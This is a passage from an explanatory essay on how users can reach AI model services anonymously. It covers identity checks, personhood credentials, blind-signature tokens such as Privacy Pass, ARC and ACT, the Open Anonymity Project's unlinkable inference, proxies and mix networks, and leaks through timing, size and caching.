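When α is 0.1, this is about 0.95. The loss is small on average, but it falls on newcomers who have done nothing wrong. Friedman and Resnick prove that when turnover is below 30 percent, no other stable pattern of behaviour does substantially better.

An AI provider can impose dues by giving new accounts low limits or no access to its most capable models. This would hamper someone who needs a steady supply of accounts, such as a fraudster who sends messages in bulk. But Friedman and Resnick's players behave well because they want to keep playing, and the man planning a murder has little reason to care whether he can keep using the service.

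An entry fee high enough to deter rich cheaters also excludes poor people. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a player stays for ten rounds on average and expects to gain at most 10 in total. Cheating once gains 1, and a rich player feels a payment only a hundredth as much as a poor one. The fee therefore has to exceed 100 to deter rich players, but no poor player will pay more than 10. A fee for AI accounts would have the same problem, since an organised fraudster can afford more than a student.

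Most applications currently make it easy for a user to return under a new account. OpenAI advises developers to make users register and log in, perhaps through an existing Gmail or LinkedIn account, and adds that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces risk further. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, argue that email addresses and phone numbers are not scarce enough to show that two accounts belong to different people. They cite an estimate that the underground trade in account registration was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022. That range is too wide to establish the trade's size, but the trade clearly exists.

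Friedman and Resnick propose a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary checks who a person is and certifies one pseudonym for them in each arena, using a blind signature so that it doesn't learn which pseudonym it has certified. People could still use ordinary, replaceable pseudonyms, but others would have good reason to distrust them.

### Identity checks

AI companies have mostly taken the more direct approach of asking some users who they are. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes an identity check that users may face when they want certain capabilities or during routine account reviews. They need a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A contractor, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic doesn't copy them but can view them when needed, for instance to review an appeal.

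OpenAI also occasionally asks users for a government ID, and its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* states that there are no exceptions. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, each person can verify only one account or organisation, and the company may block people who try to verify more. This is stricter than the original rule, which let one ID verify an organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Biometric Update also reports that OpenAI's programme for people who want fewer restrictions for cybersecurity work checks their ID and other signals, such as the condition of their device. Since October 2026, OpenAI has also required individuals in this programme to have a paid plan and a hardware security key.

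The one-account rule makes a verified account hard to replace. But OpenAI lets people who fail verification keep the access they already have, so the rule mainly protects the features that require verification. Someone who needs only an ordinary chatbot can often skip the check.

The most obvious objection to checking IDs is that the provider or its contractor ends up with the patient's name and face, when the provider only needed to recognise her if she came back. TechRadar reported that Anthropic's announcement worried some users for this reason. Anthropic says it does not train models on the data and shares it only with its fraud prevention partners or in response to valid legal demands. The check thus creates a record that a court can order the company to produce, as the Finnish court ordered Helsingius to do.

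Such checks are also becoming less reliable. Adler and colleagues point out that AI can produce faces and videos that pass them, and that criminals can buy photographs of real people holding up their passports. The checks sometimes reject honest people too. OpenAI says its staff can't manually override a result, although some users may get a retry or an appeal.

Anthropic's age check is less intrusive. A company called Yoti estimates the user's age from a selfie or reads it from a document, then deletes the data and tells Anthropic only whether the user passed. A contractor could not check for banned users this way, because recognizing a returning person requires keeping some information about everyone who came before.

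### Personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues propose to leave that memory with an issuer, such as a tax authority, that never learns where people use their credentials. The issuer checks that someone is a real person who has not already received a credential from it, then gives her one. When the patient signs up with an AI provider, her phone proves that she holds a valid credential without revealing which one, and gives the provider a pseudonym that works only there. Another service receives a different pseudonym. Even if the two services and the issuer pool their records, they should not be able to connect her pseudonyms through the credential. If the provider bans someone, he can't use the same credential to get a second pseudonym there.

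This offers nearly everything the keyed hash lacks. It works across applications, and no developer has to hold a table of names. But the details are still unsettled. Adler and colleagues defined what such a system should do and left the choice of design open. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) has only this year begun to give the idea a formal foundation.

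Adler and colleagues want several issuers, each of which gives a person one credential, so that no single institution decides who may go online. The price is that a banned user gets more chances. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, states the limit for a related scheme as

N ≤ k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ,

where N is the number of times one person can appear as a new visitor to a site in a given period, and each k is the number of appearances that one issuer allows. If a provider accepts three issuers that allow one each, a banned person may have two more tries. Friedman and Resnick expected a single issuer for each arena, because competing issuers would have to tell one another whom they had served. Potential users disagree too. In a user study with a similar title, *Personhood Credentials* (2025), three participants preferred one issuer, such as the government, and three others wanted power spread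 over several.

The European Union is the most likely place for such a system to appear soon. Its member states must offer residents a digital identity wallet by the end of December 2026, and the wallet can create a separate pseudonym for each service. But Porcelli points out that under the current plans users can delete a pseudonym and get another, so a service cannot enforce a limit per person. A service could count the underlying identity credentials instead, but that would make their holders recognisable, and it would stop working once wallets hold several copies of a credential and show each copy only once. Anthropic and OpenAI also don't currently accept digital IDs for identity checks, so neither would accept the wallet.

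Even a system that works as designed can't stop people from lending or selling their credentials. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) examines Idena, a blockchain network that tried to give each person one account. Everyone had to take a test at the same time, with two minutes to solve six picture puzzles, so that nobody could take it for many accounts. Bots failed to get in, but 23 operators controlled at least 40 percent of the accounts by May 2022. Most of the large pools consisted of real people who had handed over their keys, at best for a share of the rewards, which could be as low as $2 to $14 for half an hour's work every one to three weeks. Nikulin, a founder of Idena, had no obvious reason to exaggerate its failure.

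Idena paid a reward for every account, which made collecting accounts profitable. A credential for an AI service would pay nothing by itself, so its price would depend on how badly a banned person wanted to return. The seller would also risk losing his own access to that provider, though this would deter only people who want that access. Renting credentials would probably be less common than on Idena, but someone planning a serious crime needs only one willing seller.

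Other people may be unable to get a credential. Adler and colleagues note that about 850 million people have no official identity document, and that a hostile government could deny credentials to its critics. In Porcelli's scheme, the state could similarly stop someone from getting new tokens by revoking her identity credential, although tokens she already held would work until they expired. People may also hold back if they suspect, even wrongly, that a credential can be traced to their name.

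Finally, mistaken bans are more serious when people cannot replace their pseudonyms. Someone wrongly banned today can usually open another account, as abusers do. With one pseudonym per person, a ban that the provider cannot lift could keep that person out for as long as their credential lasts. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement could hurt people who break a rule by accident, and they ask services to make their rules easy to find and understand. That does not help someone who broke no rule, so a provider that adopts such credentials also needs a way to reverse its bans. It could let pseudonyms expire instead, but then the people it banned for good reason would also return.

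## Proving a right to use a model without an account name

Even a well-made pseudonym links a user's requests to each other, which the provider often doesn't need. If the provider only wants to know that a user has paid, or that an issuer has checked her, it could accept something like the library's unmarked tokens. But anyone can copy a digital token. An issuer could deal with copies by numbering the tokens, signing each number and rejecting any number that came back twice. But it could then also record who received each number, and recognise the patient with the lump in her neck when she spent her token.

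Chaum, who invented the mix, also worked on this problem and called his goal "security without identification". *Anonymous credentials* (2025), an article by Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from attack, traces the idea to his 1985 work. A person gets a credential from an issuer and later proves that she holds it. The proof reveals nothing else, and nobody can link it to the occasion when she got the credential. The organisation relies on the proof for its security, so it doesn't need to know who she is.

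### Signing a number without seeing it

The simplest tool for this is the blind signature, a signature on a message that the signer cannot see. Chaum's version uses RSA, a form of public-key encryption in which all calculations are modulo a number n, so that only the remainder after division by n counts. The issuer publishes n and a second number e, and keeps a third number d secret. It chooses them so that raising a number m to the power d and then to the power e gives m again:

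(mᵈ)ᵉ = m (mod n).

The signature on m is mᵈ. Only the issuer can make it, because only the issuer knows d. Anyone can check it by raising it to the power e and seeing whether the result is m.

To get a signature on m without showing it, the patient picks a random number r, the blinding factor, and sends m × rᵉ. The issuer signs what it receives:

(m × rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ × rᵉᵈ = mᵈ × r (mod n).

She divides by r and has mᵈ, an ordinary signature on m.

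With small numbers, let n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7. Her message is 5 and her blinding factor is 2.

| Step | Calculation | Remainder modulo 33 | Does the issuer see the result now? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She blinds the message | 5 × 2³ = 40 | 7 | Yes |
| The issuer signs | 7⁷ = 823,543 | 28 | Yes |
| She removes the blinding factor | 28 ÷ 2 = 14 | 14 | No |
| Anyone checks the signature | 14³ = 2,744 | 5 | Only once she spends the token |

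The issuer now has 7 and 28 in its records, perhaps beside her name. Later somebody spends a token with the message 5 and the signature 14. The issuer can't connect this token to its record, because 7 could have come from a different message. If she had chosen the message 8 and the blinding factor 14, she would also have sent 7, since 8 × 14³ = 21,952, which leaves 7 when divided by 33. Every message that shares no factor with 33 has a blinding factor that fits. The record therefore matches all these tokens equally well, so a faster computer would not help the issuer find hers.

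Hoepman points out in *Two Faces of Blindness* that people often confuse two properties of blind signatures. The first is that the signer can't see the message when signing, and the second is that the signer can't later tell in which session it made a particular signature. The patient needs the second, because the provider will see her message anyway when she spends the token.

The toy version is easy to break because anyone can factor 33 and work out d, so real systems use an n of about 2,048 bits. A forger could also pick a signature first and work out which message it fits. If he picks 4, its cube is 64, which leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 33, so 4 is a valid signature on 31. Real systems prevent this by hashing the message and adding padding before the issuer signs it, so the forger would need to find a message that hashes to the number he happened to get.

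Because the issuer can't read what it signs, the key has to show what the signature is worth. One key might stand for a single request to a cheap model and another for a single request to an expensive one. For language-model subscriptions, Mao, Liao and Liu (2024) use partially blind signatures, a variant in which the signer can see an agreed part of the message. With a time-limited subscription, the subscriber can make as many requests as she likes until it expires.

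A dishonest issuer could also use keys and visible parts to link tokens to the people who received them. If it signed the patient's tokens with a key it used for nobody else, it would recognise every one of them. Her software therefore has to check that she is getting the same key as everyone else, and that any visible part, such as an expiry date, is shared by many people.

### Privacy Pass

Privacy Pass is the best-known system of this kind. According to *Privacy Pass is Anamorphic* (Kutyłowski and Sobolewski, 2026), its designers wanted to spare people from repeatedly solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. A person would prove once that she was human and receive a batch of tokens to skip later puzzles. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, has since standardised it. Blind RSA signatures are also widely used.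 *Probe Security Without Identification*, a document from the internet censorship measurement group OONI, lists Apple's relay service and Google One's VPN among the services built on them.

Cloudflare wants to use such tokens so that websites can limit the AI agents that visit them without learning whose agents they are. The same steps work if the patient is asking an AI provider a question:

1. Her software generates a random string of 32 bytes, the nullifier, and blinds it.
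2. The issuer makes sure that she is entitled to a token. For example, she might have to log in, and the limit might be 100 tokens an hour. It then signs the blinded nullifier.
3. Her software removes the blinding. The token consists of the nullifier and the signature.
4. She sends the token with her question. The provider checks the signature and looks for the nullifier in its list of spent ones. If it isn't there, the provider adds it and answers.

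The last check makes copying pointless, since only the first copy used will work. The list needs little storage. At a million requests a day, it grows by 32 megabytes daily, or about 12 gigabytes a year, and the provider can delete it whenever the issuer retires the signing key.

A provider could even issue the tokens itself. It would know that the patient had bought a hundred, but not which questions she had spent them on. Her anonymity set would be everyone who held tokens signed with the same key. Changing the key often keeps the list of spent tokens short, but it reduces her privacy because few people hold tokens signed with the new key just after each change. If she spent a token a second after collecting it, the provider could also guess from the timing that it was hers.

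Cloudflare says this isn't enough for its purpose, partly because issuing each token takes about half a kilobyte of traffic, or 500 kilobytes for 1,000 requests. An issuer also can't set a limit per website. A user can't safely use one token at two sites, because the sites could compare nullifiers and connect the visits. If she receives 100 tokens, that is her limit for all sites together.

The third matters most to an AI provider, because an issuer can't revoke a token after issuing it. As with the library's tokens, the provider can refuse an appalling request but can't recognise the sender's remaining tokens. Smaller batches would not solve this, because the provider can't tell the issuer whom to refuse next time.

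### Credentials that cover many requests

Two newer schemes replace the batch of tokens with one reusable credential. Both rely on *zero-knowledge proofs*, which convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything more. The user can prove that she has a valid credential without showing the credential itself, which the checker would recognise if she showed it again.

With Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC), the issuer grants one credential with a limit of N uses, and the user's software derives up to N single-use tokens from it. In outline, the software computes each token's tag from a secret in the credential, the name of the site and a counter that can take N values, then proves that it computed the tag correctly. If the user repeats a counter value at a site, the same tag appears twice and the site refuses the second request. Tags with different counter values or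 for different sites look unrelated. She can therefore make N requests at each site, which removes Cloudflare's second limit, and send many at once.

Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) work more like a prepaid card that the shop replaces at every purchase. Schlesinger and Katz (2026), in *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, specify the scheme for uses that include paying for requests to an API. Suppose the patient has a token worth 100 credits and asks a question that might cost up to 10:

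1. She reveals the token's nullifier and the amount, 10. She proves that the token is valid and that its balance covers the amount, but doesn't reveal the balance.
2. The provider checks that the nullifier is new and records it.
3. The answer turns out to cost only 6 credits, so the provider decides to return 4.
4. The provider signs a new token without seeing its nullifier or its balance.

If c is the old balance, s the amount she offered and t the amount returned, the new balance is

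c − s + t = 100 − 10 + 4 = 94.

The provider has seen the 10 and the 4 but not the 100 or the 94. This suits language models because nobody knows the length of an answer in advance.

The proof about the balance has to stop users from spending more credits than they have. ACT does its arithmetic modulo a prime number of about 7 × 10⁷⁵, so if someone with 3 credits could spend 10, his balance would become that prime minus 7, and he would never run out. The user therefore proves that her remaining balance fits in a fixed number of binary digits. In the example, 90 is 1011010 in binary, which fits in eight digits, while the prime minus 7 would need about 252.

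Each ACT token also carries a value called the request context, which the provider sees both when it issues the token and when the user spends it. If every customer had a different context, the provider could track each one from purchase to purchase despite the other precautions. As with keys, the user's software should accept only a value that many customers share.

Cloudflare measured the cost of these schemes. For 1,000 requests, its figures come to roughly this:

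| Scheme | Server time to issue | Server time to check | Data to issue | Data to use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy Pass, blind RSA | 2.7 seconds | 0.04 seconds | 512 KB | 300 KB |
| Privacy Pass, privately verifiable | 0.1 seconds | 0.06 seconds | 64 KB | 96 KB |
| ARC | 0.001 seconds | 0.74 seconds | 0.7 KB | 288 KB |
| ACT | 0.0003 seconds | 1.8 seconds | 0.3 KB | 2,008 KB |

In the new schemes, issuing takes very little computation and most of the work happens at each use. Cloudflare's conclusion that ordinary tokens currently take less server time holds for the privately verifiable kind, which only someone with the issuer's private key can check, but blind RSA tokens take more server time overall than either new scheme. For an AI provider the differences hardly matter, since even ACT adds less than two milliseconds of server time to an answer that takes seconds to write.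 The stronger reasons for choosing one scheme over another are what it lets a user do and what it lets a provider prevent.

ARC alone doesn't remove the third limit, because a user can always use up the N requests. Cloudflare suggests pairing it with ordinary tokens. The user shows the credential and one token with each request, and receives a new token if the server is satisfied. To exclude a user, the server keeps the token and doesn't replace it. But the user has to wait for one request to finish before sending another to a different site, and if one site excludes her, she loses access to all of them. The server also has to base its decision on a single request.

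ACT also carries a balance over from one request to the next. Cloudflare proposes that a server deduct more credits for suspicious requests. If an ordinary question uses 1 credit and a suspicious one uses 20, someone with 100 credits can ask only five suspicious questions. All five reduce the same balance without revealing to the server that they came from one person.

That would hamper someone who keeps probing for dangerous biological information, but not someone who splits his plan into a dozen harmless-looking questions, since each would use only 1 credit. A patient who asks about overdoses of her own medicine might lose extra credits by mistake, and to appeal, she would have to show which conversations were hers. A provider that sells credits for money should probably keep a separate allowance for conduct, so that users don't lose money over a false alarm.

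ACT also makes a user wait for each new token before sending the next request. Someone chatting would hardly notice, but a program that sends dozens of requests at once would need ARC or several smaller ACT tokens.

Both new schemes are privately verifiable, so whoever checks a credential needs the issuer's private key and could issue credentials too. This is fine for a provider that sells its own credits. It would be awkward if a tax authority issued personhood credentials, because the authority would have to let every AI company issue them as well. Cloudflare says that publicly verifiable versions are possible but less efficient.

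Neither scheme is a finished standard. In October 2025 Cloudflare described both as under discussion in the IETF's Privacy Pass working group, and Kutyłowski and Sobolewski still cite ARC as a draft in 2026. Schlesinger and Katz published the February 2026 draft of ACT through a research group of the IETF's sister organisation, as an informational document rather than a standard. Such drafts expire after six months unless a new version replaces them, and this one was due to expire on 17 August 2026. Details can change between versions, so anyone building on ACT would need to check for a newer one first.

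A different proposal, *ZK API Usage Credits*, would have users deposit money once and then prove anonymously that it covers their requests.

### One request through the Open Anonymity Project

Blind-signed tokens already give people access to commercial AI models. Ken Liu and Erik Chi, doctoral students at Stanford and the University of Michigan, created the Open Anonymity Project and described its approach in *Unlinkable Inference as a User Privacy Architecture* (2026). Inference means running a model to get an answer, and they call it unlinkable when nobody can connect a person's sessions to her or to each other.

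*Open Anonymity Station*, the guide to the Open Anonymity Project's server software, describes the process. Suppose the patient wants to ask about her lump. Her browser first gets blind-signed tickets from a ticket issuer, which may know who she is. It then presents a ticket to a server called a station. The station checks the signature and gives her a short-lived access key, which it creates with its own account at OpenRouter, the gateway. Her browser uses that key to send the question to OpenRouter without going through the station, and OpenRouter passes it to the provider.

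| Party | Knows who bought the tickets | Sees the unblinded ticket | Sees the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ticket issuer | Possibly | No | No |
| Station | No | Yes | No |
| OpenRouter | No | No | Yes |
| Provider | No | No | Yes |

The user's browser gets a new key for each session. Questions within a session are linked so that the model can follow the conversation, but separate sessions have no visible connection. Open Anonymity Project's *oa-chat*, the guide to the chat program, says that an observer could not tell whether 100 requests came from one person or from 100. An application could instead send a new pseudonym for each session, but its developer could still connect the pseudonyms, whereas nobody holds a record linking the session keys.

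The project says that users need not trust any of the components it operates. This is fair for the ticket exchange if everyone's tickets are signed with the same key, because the station then can't work out who bought a ticket, even with the ticket issuer's help. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) counts the project among the anonymizing proxies, and warns that their users have no formal proof that a proxy won't mishandle their prompts. That warning applies better to services that relay prompts than to the station, which never receives them. The patient has to trust OpenRouter instead, because it does receive the prompts.

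She also has to trust the provider with her question, which the project doesn't claim to hide. A verifier program uses the gateway's own interfaces to check that each station has its privacy settings switched on. The program runs in a protected area of an AMD processor that can prove which code is running. The check depends on AMD's hardware. It can show that a setting is on, but not what a company does with a prompt after receiving it.

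The ticket doesn't hide her network address either. Any server that her browser contacts directly can see it, so the scheme also needs a route that conceals it. Her anonymity set includes only the people who use the same station at about the same time.

Liu explains which prompts the scheme can protect in *Your AI Chats Aren’t Private (And How “Unlinkable Inference” Can Help)*, a May 2026 episode of the podcast The Brave Technologist. Some questions are sensitive only when attached to a name, such as where to get antidepressants in Palo Alto, which many people might ask. Other prompts identify the writer by their content, such as a CV followed by an hour of therapy. Unlinkable inference protects the first kind, which includes the patient's question about a lump in the neck unless she mentions her employer and her town. The project also offers a tool that removes identifying details from prompts,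 but Pham and colleagues found that it made almost no difference to their attempts to re-identify people.

Under this arrangement, the provider can hardly exclude anyone. It can refuse a request, and the station might cancel the key used for it, but the user can present another ticket and return unrecognized. The obvious remaining sanction is to close the station's account, so a station is as vulnerable as any other proxy to people who abuse it to get it shut down.

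### When the user's own software is hostile

All these schemes assume that nobody has rigged how the user's software picks its random numbers. Kutyłowski and Sobolewski proved that if someone has, tokens from the three main variants of Privacy Pass (blind RSA tokens, privately verifiable tokens and ARC) can carry hidden marks that identify the user. The marked tokens work normally, and an auditor can't tell them from unmarked ones, even with the issuer's private signing key.

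To see how such a mark could work with the earlier numbers, suppose the company that wrote the patient's app shares a secret with the issuer. The app calculates the blinding factor from the secret and her message, instead of choosing it at random as it should. For the message 5 it gets 2, which looks as random as any other number. When someone later spends a token with the message 5, the issuer repeats the calculation and also gets 2. It works out that 5 × 2³ leaves a remainder of 7, looks up 7 in its records and finds the patient's name.

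Kutyłowski and Sobolewski's constructions are more elaborate and can carry an encrypted message, such as a customer number. They can encrypt it with a public key, so an investigator who takes the device apart and finds that key still can't read earlier marks. The issuer can also deny that a decryption key exists, since the normal protocol doesn't need one.

This is a problem in Privacy Pass only for people whose software is malicious. A malicious chat app could more simply send someone a copy of everything its user types. But a person watching her network traffic might notice the extra copy, whereas a mark hidden in her tokens adds no traffic. The mark could also come from a part of the device that has no access to her prompts, such as a security chip that handles only the tokens.

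The Open Anonymity Project publishes its source code, so a careful user can run her own copy of its chat program instead of loading it from a website. A website could send her a different version from the one that experts inspected. Kutyłowski and Sobolewski point out that running her own copy isn't enough if her operating system changes the program as it runs.

They also propose defending blind RSA tokens with a separate watchdog program, which sits between the app and the issuer and adds its own randomness. In the example, the watchdog multiplies the 7 by 4³, which leaves 19, and sends the 19 to the issuer. It divides the signature by 4 before passing it back, so the app can't detect the change. When the issuer later searches its records for 7, it finds only 19. However, an app can prevent this by encrypting its connection to the issuer or signing its messages. For some of their other constructions,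 Kutyłowski and Sobolewski prove that no watchdog can remove the mark without making the token invalid.

Efforts to stop people from selling their tokens are likely to make this worse. An ordinary Privacy Pass token works for whoever holds it, and ACT lets a holder transfer a token safely by spending zero credits and giving the buyer the new token. Matthew Green's illustrated primer *Anonymous credentials* warns that a thief can also clone a stolen credential many times without detection if nothing limits its use. The natural remedy for both problems is to lock credentials into a chip that users can't open. Kutyłowski and Sobolewski expect this for the European identity wallet, whose rules require secure hardware. But a chip that prevents its owner from copying a credential also prevents her from checking how it generates random numbers.

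Some companies want to add such a mark deliberately. Researchers have extended Privacy Pass so that an issuer can put one secret bit into a token, for instance to flag a high-risk user without her knowledge. One bit divides 10,000 users into two groups, which may still be large enough to hide in. But each further bit can halve the groups again, so ten bits would leave about ten people in each.

Kutyłowski and Sobolewski suggest that hidden marks could also be used to identify abusers lawfully. Several independent parties, such as the issuer and a non-profit organisation, would each hold part of the decryption key, and nobody could read a mark unless enough of them agreed. This resembles Chaum's proposal for unmasking a defaulter with the help of every mix, and it would work with existing Privacy Pass servers. It would need apps that users can't modify, since anyone planning a crime would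 otherwise remove the mark. A provider that wants this power should say so openly, because users can't detect the mark or find out how often somebody reads it.

For an ordinary access scheme without such a power, the best precaution is to keep the maker of the app independent of the issuer, because the attack needs the app maker to plant the mark and the issuer to supply the records needed to interpret it. If one provider writes the app, issues the tokens and answers the questions, its users have to take unlinkability on trust.

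## Hiding where a request comes from

Even if the patient's software handles her tokens carefully, her request still comes from a network address that can be traced to her. To hide that address from the provider, she has to send the request through an intermediary. The simplest choice is a single proxy, such as DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai or Leo, the assistant in the Brave browser. Oblivious HTTP, an internet standard, divides the work between two relays, and Tor, a network run by volunteers, divides it among three. Researchers have also designed routes for AI models. *ProxyGPT* (2024) sends a stranger's question through a volunteer's own chatbot account. In *Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference*, Liao (2025) proposes funion, which carries requests through a mix network.

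| Route | Who knows her network address | Who can read her question | Cost in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One proxy | The proxy | The proxy and the provider | One extra stop |
| Oblivious HTTP | The first relay | The second relay and the provider | Two extra stops, and the answer may arrive all at once |
| Tor | The first relay | The provider | Three extra stops |
| ProxyGPT | Tor's first relay | The volunteer and the provider | Tor's three extra stops, plus the volunteer's browser |
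| funion | The gateway into the network | The computer that runs the model | About 9 extra seconds |

### Proxies, relays and volunteers

Pham and colleagues liken a single proxy to a VPN for prompts. It works with almost any model and allows features such as web search, and the extra stop adds little time compared with generating an answer. DuckDuckGo promises that chats through its proxy are private, anonymised and not used to train models, according to Tech.co's *Want to Use ChatGPT Anonymously?* But the patient has to take this on trust, because the proxy handles both her address and her question, and its operator, like Helsingius, could connect the two.

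With Oblivious HTTP, her software encrypts the question so that only the second of two relays can read it, and sends it to the first. The first relay receives her address but forwards only the encrypted question, so the second sees the first relay's address instead of hers. The second relay passes the question to the provider, which may run that relay itself. The reply returns the same way. The relays' operators can link her to the question only by combining their data, so they should be different companies.

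The extra stops add little delay, but in the standard's basic form the reply comes back as one encrypted message, so she can't start reading while the model is still writing. Liao cites a benchmark in which Llama 3.3 70B starts to answer after 0.1 seconds and takes 19.4 seconds to write 1,000 tokens, the units in which models process text. Someone waiting for that whole answer would wait 19 seconds longer before seeing any text. Sending the reply in parts avoids this, but it also lets an observer see when each part arrives.

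Tor wraps a connection in layers of encryption, much as the cypherpunk remailers did with messages. The operator of the first relay can see the patient's address, and the operator of the last can see which provider she is contacting. None of the operators can read her question, because her connection to the provider has its own encryption. Tor doesn't hide her if she logs in to an account, so she would also need something like a blind-signed ticket. Tor publishes the addresses of its last relays, so a provider can easily block them all.

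ProxyGPT lets users query a chatbot through a volunteer's account, so they don't need their own. The user reaches the volunteer over Tor, and the volunteer's browser submits the question to the chatbot and returns the answer, so each exchange takes longer than it would over Tor alone.

The provider sees only the volunteer. If the man planning to kill his former partner used ProxyGPT, his questions would appear in the volunteer's account, and the provider might ban the account or report the volunteer to the police. Volunteers worry about being blamed for other people's questions. They can read a question before it goes out, but this means a stranger reads about the patient's lump.

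### A mix network for model requests

Liao's design uses Echomix, a newer mix network that doesn't wait for a batch but delays each packet separately by a random time, 0.2 seconds on average. The delays follow an exponential distribution, for which

Pr(X > t + s | X > t) = Pr(X > s).

A packet that has already waited for time t is no more likely to leave in the next moment than one that has just arrived. An observer who sees a packet come out therefore can't assume it went in first.

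The user and the computer that runs the model never exchange the question and the answer directly. They leave them for each other in storage:

1. The patient's software encrypts her question and stores it on a server.
2. It sends the computer one key for reading the question and another for storing an answer elsewhere.
3. The computer fetches the question.
4. It runs the model and stores the answer.
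5. Her software collects the answer.

Each step is a round trip through the mix network with nine random delays, so the expected time is

5 × 9 × 0.2 = 9 seconds.

For a short question and answer, Liao estimates a total of 13 seconds instead of 4. For an answer of 2,000 word pieces, the total is 47.6 seconds, and the network accounts for less than a fifth of it. Putting the computer in the same location as the storage servers would remove two of the round trips and cut the network delay to 5.4 seconds, but it would also put more of the system under one operator. Liao had not built the system and calculated these times from published figures.

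The patient's device also has to send dummy packets all day to hide when she is asking something. At 2.5 packets a second and 31 kilobytes each, that is about 6.7 gigabytes a day, which would be expensive on many mobile plans. Real requests replace dummies, and each needs three packets from her device, so she can send up to 50 requests a minute without visibly changing her traffic. That is plenty for a person, but a company whose software sends requests in bulk would quickly exceed it. The busiest customer in one workload study that Liao cites sent about 150 requests a second.

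Liao also works out what pairs of dishonest operators could learn. If the gateway operator who knows the patient's address colludes with a storage operator, they can compare the times she is online with the times somebody reads a stored item. Over many days they may guess which items are hers. If the gateway operator colludes with the operator of the computer that runs the model, they can tell that she sent a job and roughly how long it took. Liao maintains that they still can't link her to the stored question or answer. That claim is hard to accept, because the computer has to read a question before it can answer it.

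### How timing and size give a sender away

Encryption hides what a message contains, but someone watching the network can still see when it passes and how big it is. Suppose 10,000 customers of a proxy each send 20 requests between six and ten in the evening. That is 200,000 requests in 14,400 seconds, or about 14 a second. If an observer sees the patient's request enter the proxy and knows to within a tenth of a second when it will come out, only 1.4 other requests on average fit the timing. If one in twenty of those has a similar size, usually no other request fits both, and her anonymity set shrinks from 10,000 to one.

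This attack requires seeing traffic on both sides of the proxy. An internet company or a government may be able to do that. The provider can't with its own records alone, but it could if it obtained records from the patient's internet company. Oblivious HTTP and Tor have the same weakness as a single proxy because they forward traffic without deliberate delays. The mix network is slower because it is meant to resist this attack, using random delays, dummy traffic and packets of equal size.

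Software agents may search the web or run programs before they answer, which can leave more of a pattern in their network traffic. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) tries to recognise what such agents are doing from that traffic, using popular GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT) as test cases. Someone who could recognise a medical assistant this way would learn something about its user without reading her question.

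The model server provides further clues. In the discussion of *ZK API Usage Credits*, a former machine learning engineer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, lists the length of the answer, the wait for its first word and the time the model takes to write it. The engineer argues that a server could use these to work out which requests came from the same user, even if their tokens were unlinkable. That seems possible, but the engineer doesn't measure how often it would work. A provider that reads every prompt has better clues in the wording, so length and timing matter more to an observer who can't read the text, such as a separate company that only handles billing.

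The engineer's best evidence concerns caching. When two prompts begin with the same text, a server can reuse its work from the first, so the second answer starts sooner. If the patient's employer suspects she has asked about her lump, he can send the same model a prompt that begins the way he thinks hers did and time the response. If it starts unusually quickly, he may have guessed right.

vLLM, a widely used program for running models, had this flaw. In the tests that OSV's *Potential Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability in vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching* reports, a matching beginning of one word piece gave an AUC of 0.571, and eight word pieces gave 0.99. The AUC is the chance that timing correctly ranks a random match ahead of a random non-match, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. The tests were favourable to the attacker, since the testers had set vLLM to compare text two word pieces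 at a time. This lets someone build up a correct guess gradually, whereas with larger chunks he has to get more of the text right at once. Version 0.9.0 fixed the flaw in 2025, and the database rates its severity as low.

This shows that one customer can check a guess about another customer's prompt if both share a cache. It doesn't show that a provider can link its users' requests, which the engineer's argument requires. Hiding the patient's network address doesn't prevent such guessing. A provider can prevent it by keeping the caches separate, but then it has to know which requests belong together. The Open Anonymity Project's session keys would be enough for this, because they let a server reuse its work within one conversation without connecting the patient's conversation on Monday to the one on Thursday.

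### Fixed sizes

One remedy for leaks through size is to have everyone choose from a few standard sizes. The Hugging Face engineer suggests limits of 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 word pieces for an answer, and similar classes for prompts. The user pays a flat price for the chosen combination, however long the answer is.

This would replace refunds like those in Anonymous Credit Tokens. In the earlier example, the patient offered 10 credits and got 4 back, which revealed to the provider's billing system that her answer cost exactly 6. With a flat price, everybody who chooses the same combination pays the same amount. It also prevents a dishonest provider from refunding too little, which an anonymous user could hardly dispute without revealing who she is.

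The engineer estimates that users would pay 20 to 40 percent more because they would not use their full allowance, which is plausible for the larger sizes. If answers in the 1,024 class are spread evenly between 513 and 1,024 word pieces, the average answer uses about 768, and the user pays a third more than she would for the exact length. Short answers would be worse value. The server also cuts off any answer that exceeds its limit.

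More classes would waste less money, but fewer people would share each one. Four prompt sizes and four answer sizes make 16 combinations, so 10,000 requests spread evenly would put 625 in each. An unusual combination, such as a very long prompt with a very short answer, might contain only a handful. The server also has to pad each answer to the full size of its class to hide the length from people watching the network, though the provider can still see the length because it has the text.

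funion applies the same idea to time. The patient chooses a deadline from a public list with steps of 0.2 seconds, and the computer holds a finished answer until then. If it misses the deadline, it returns an error and she has to try again with a later one. Liao's time estimates round up only to the next step, as if she always knew how long the answer would take. In practice she would have to allow extra time.

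The steps between deadlines are also quite small. There are 200 of them in 40 seconds, so if 10,000 requests were spread evenly, only 50 would share each deadline. With two-second steps, 500 would share each deadline, but the average wait would increase by about a second even if everyone chose the best deadline.

### Hiding the question as well

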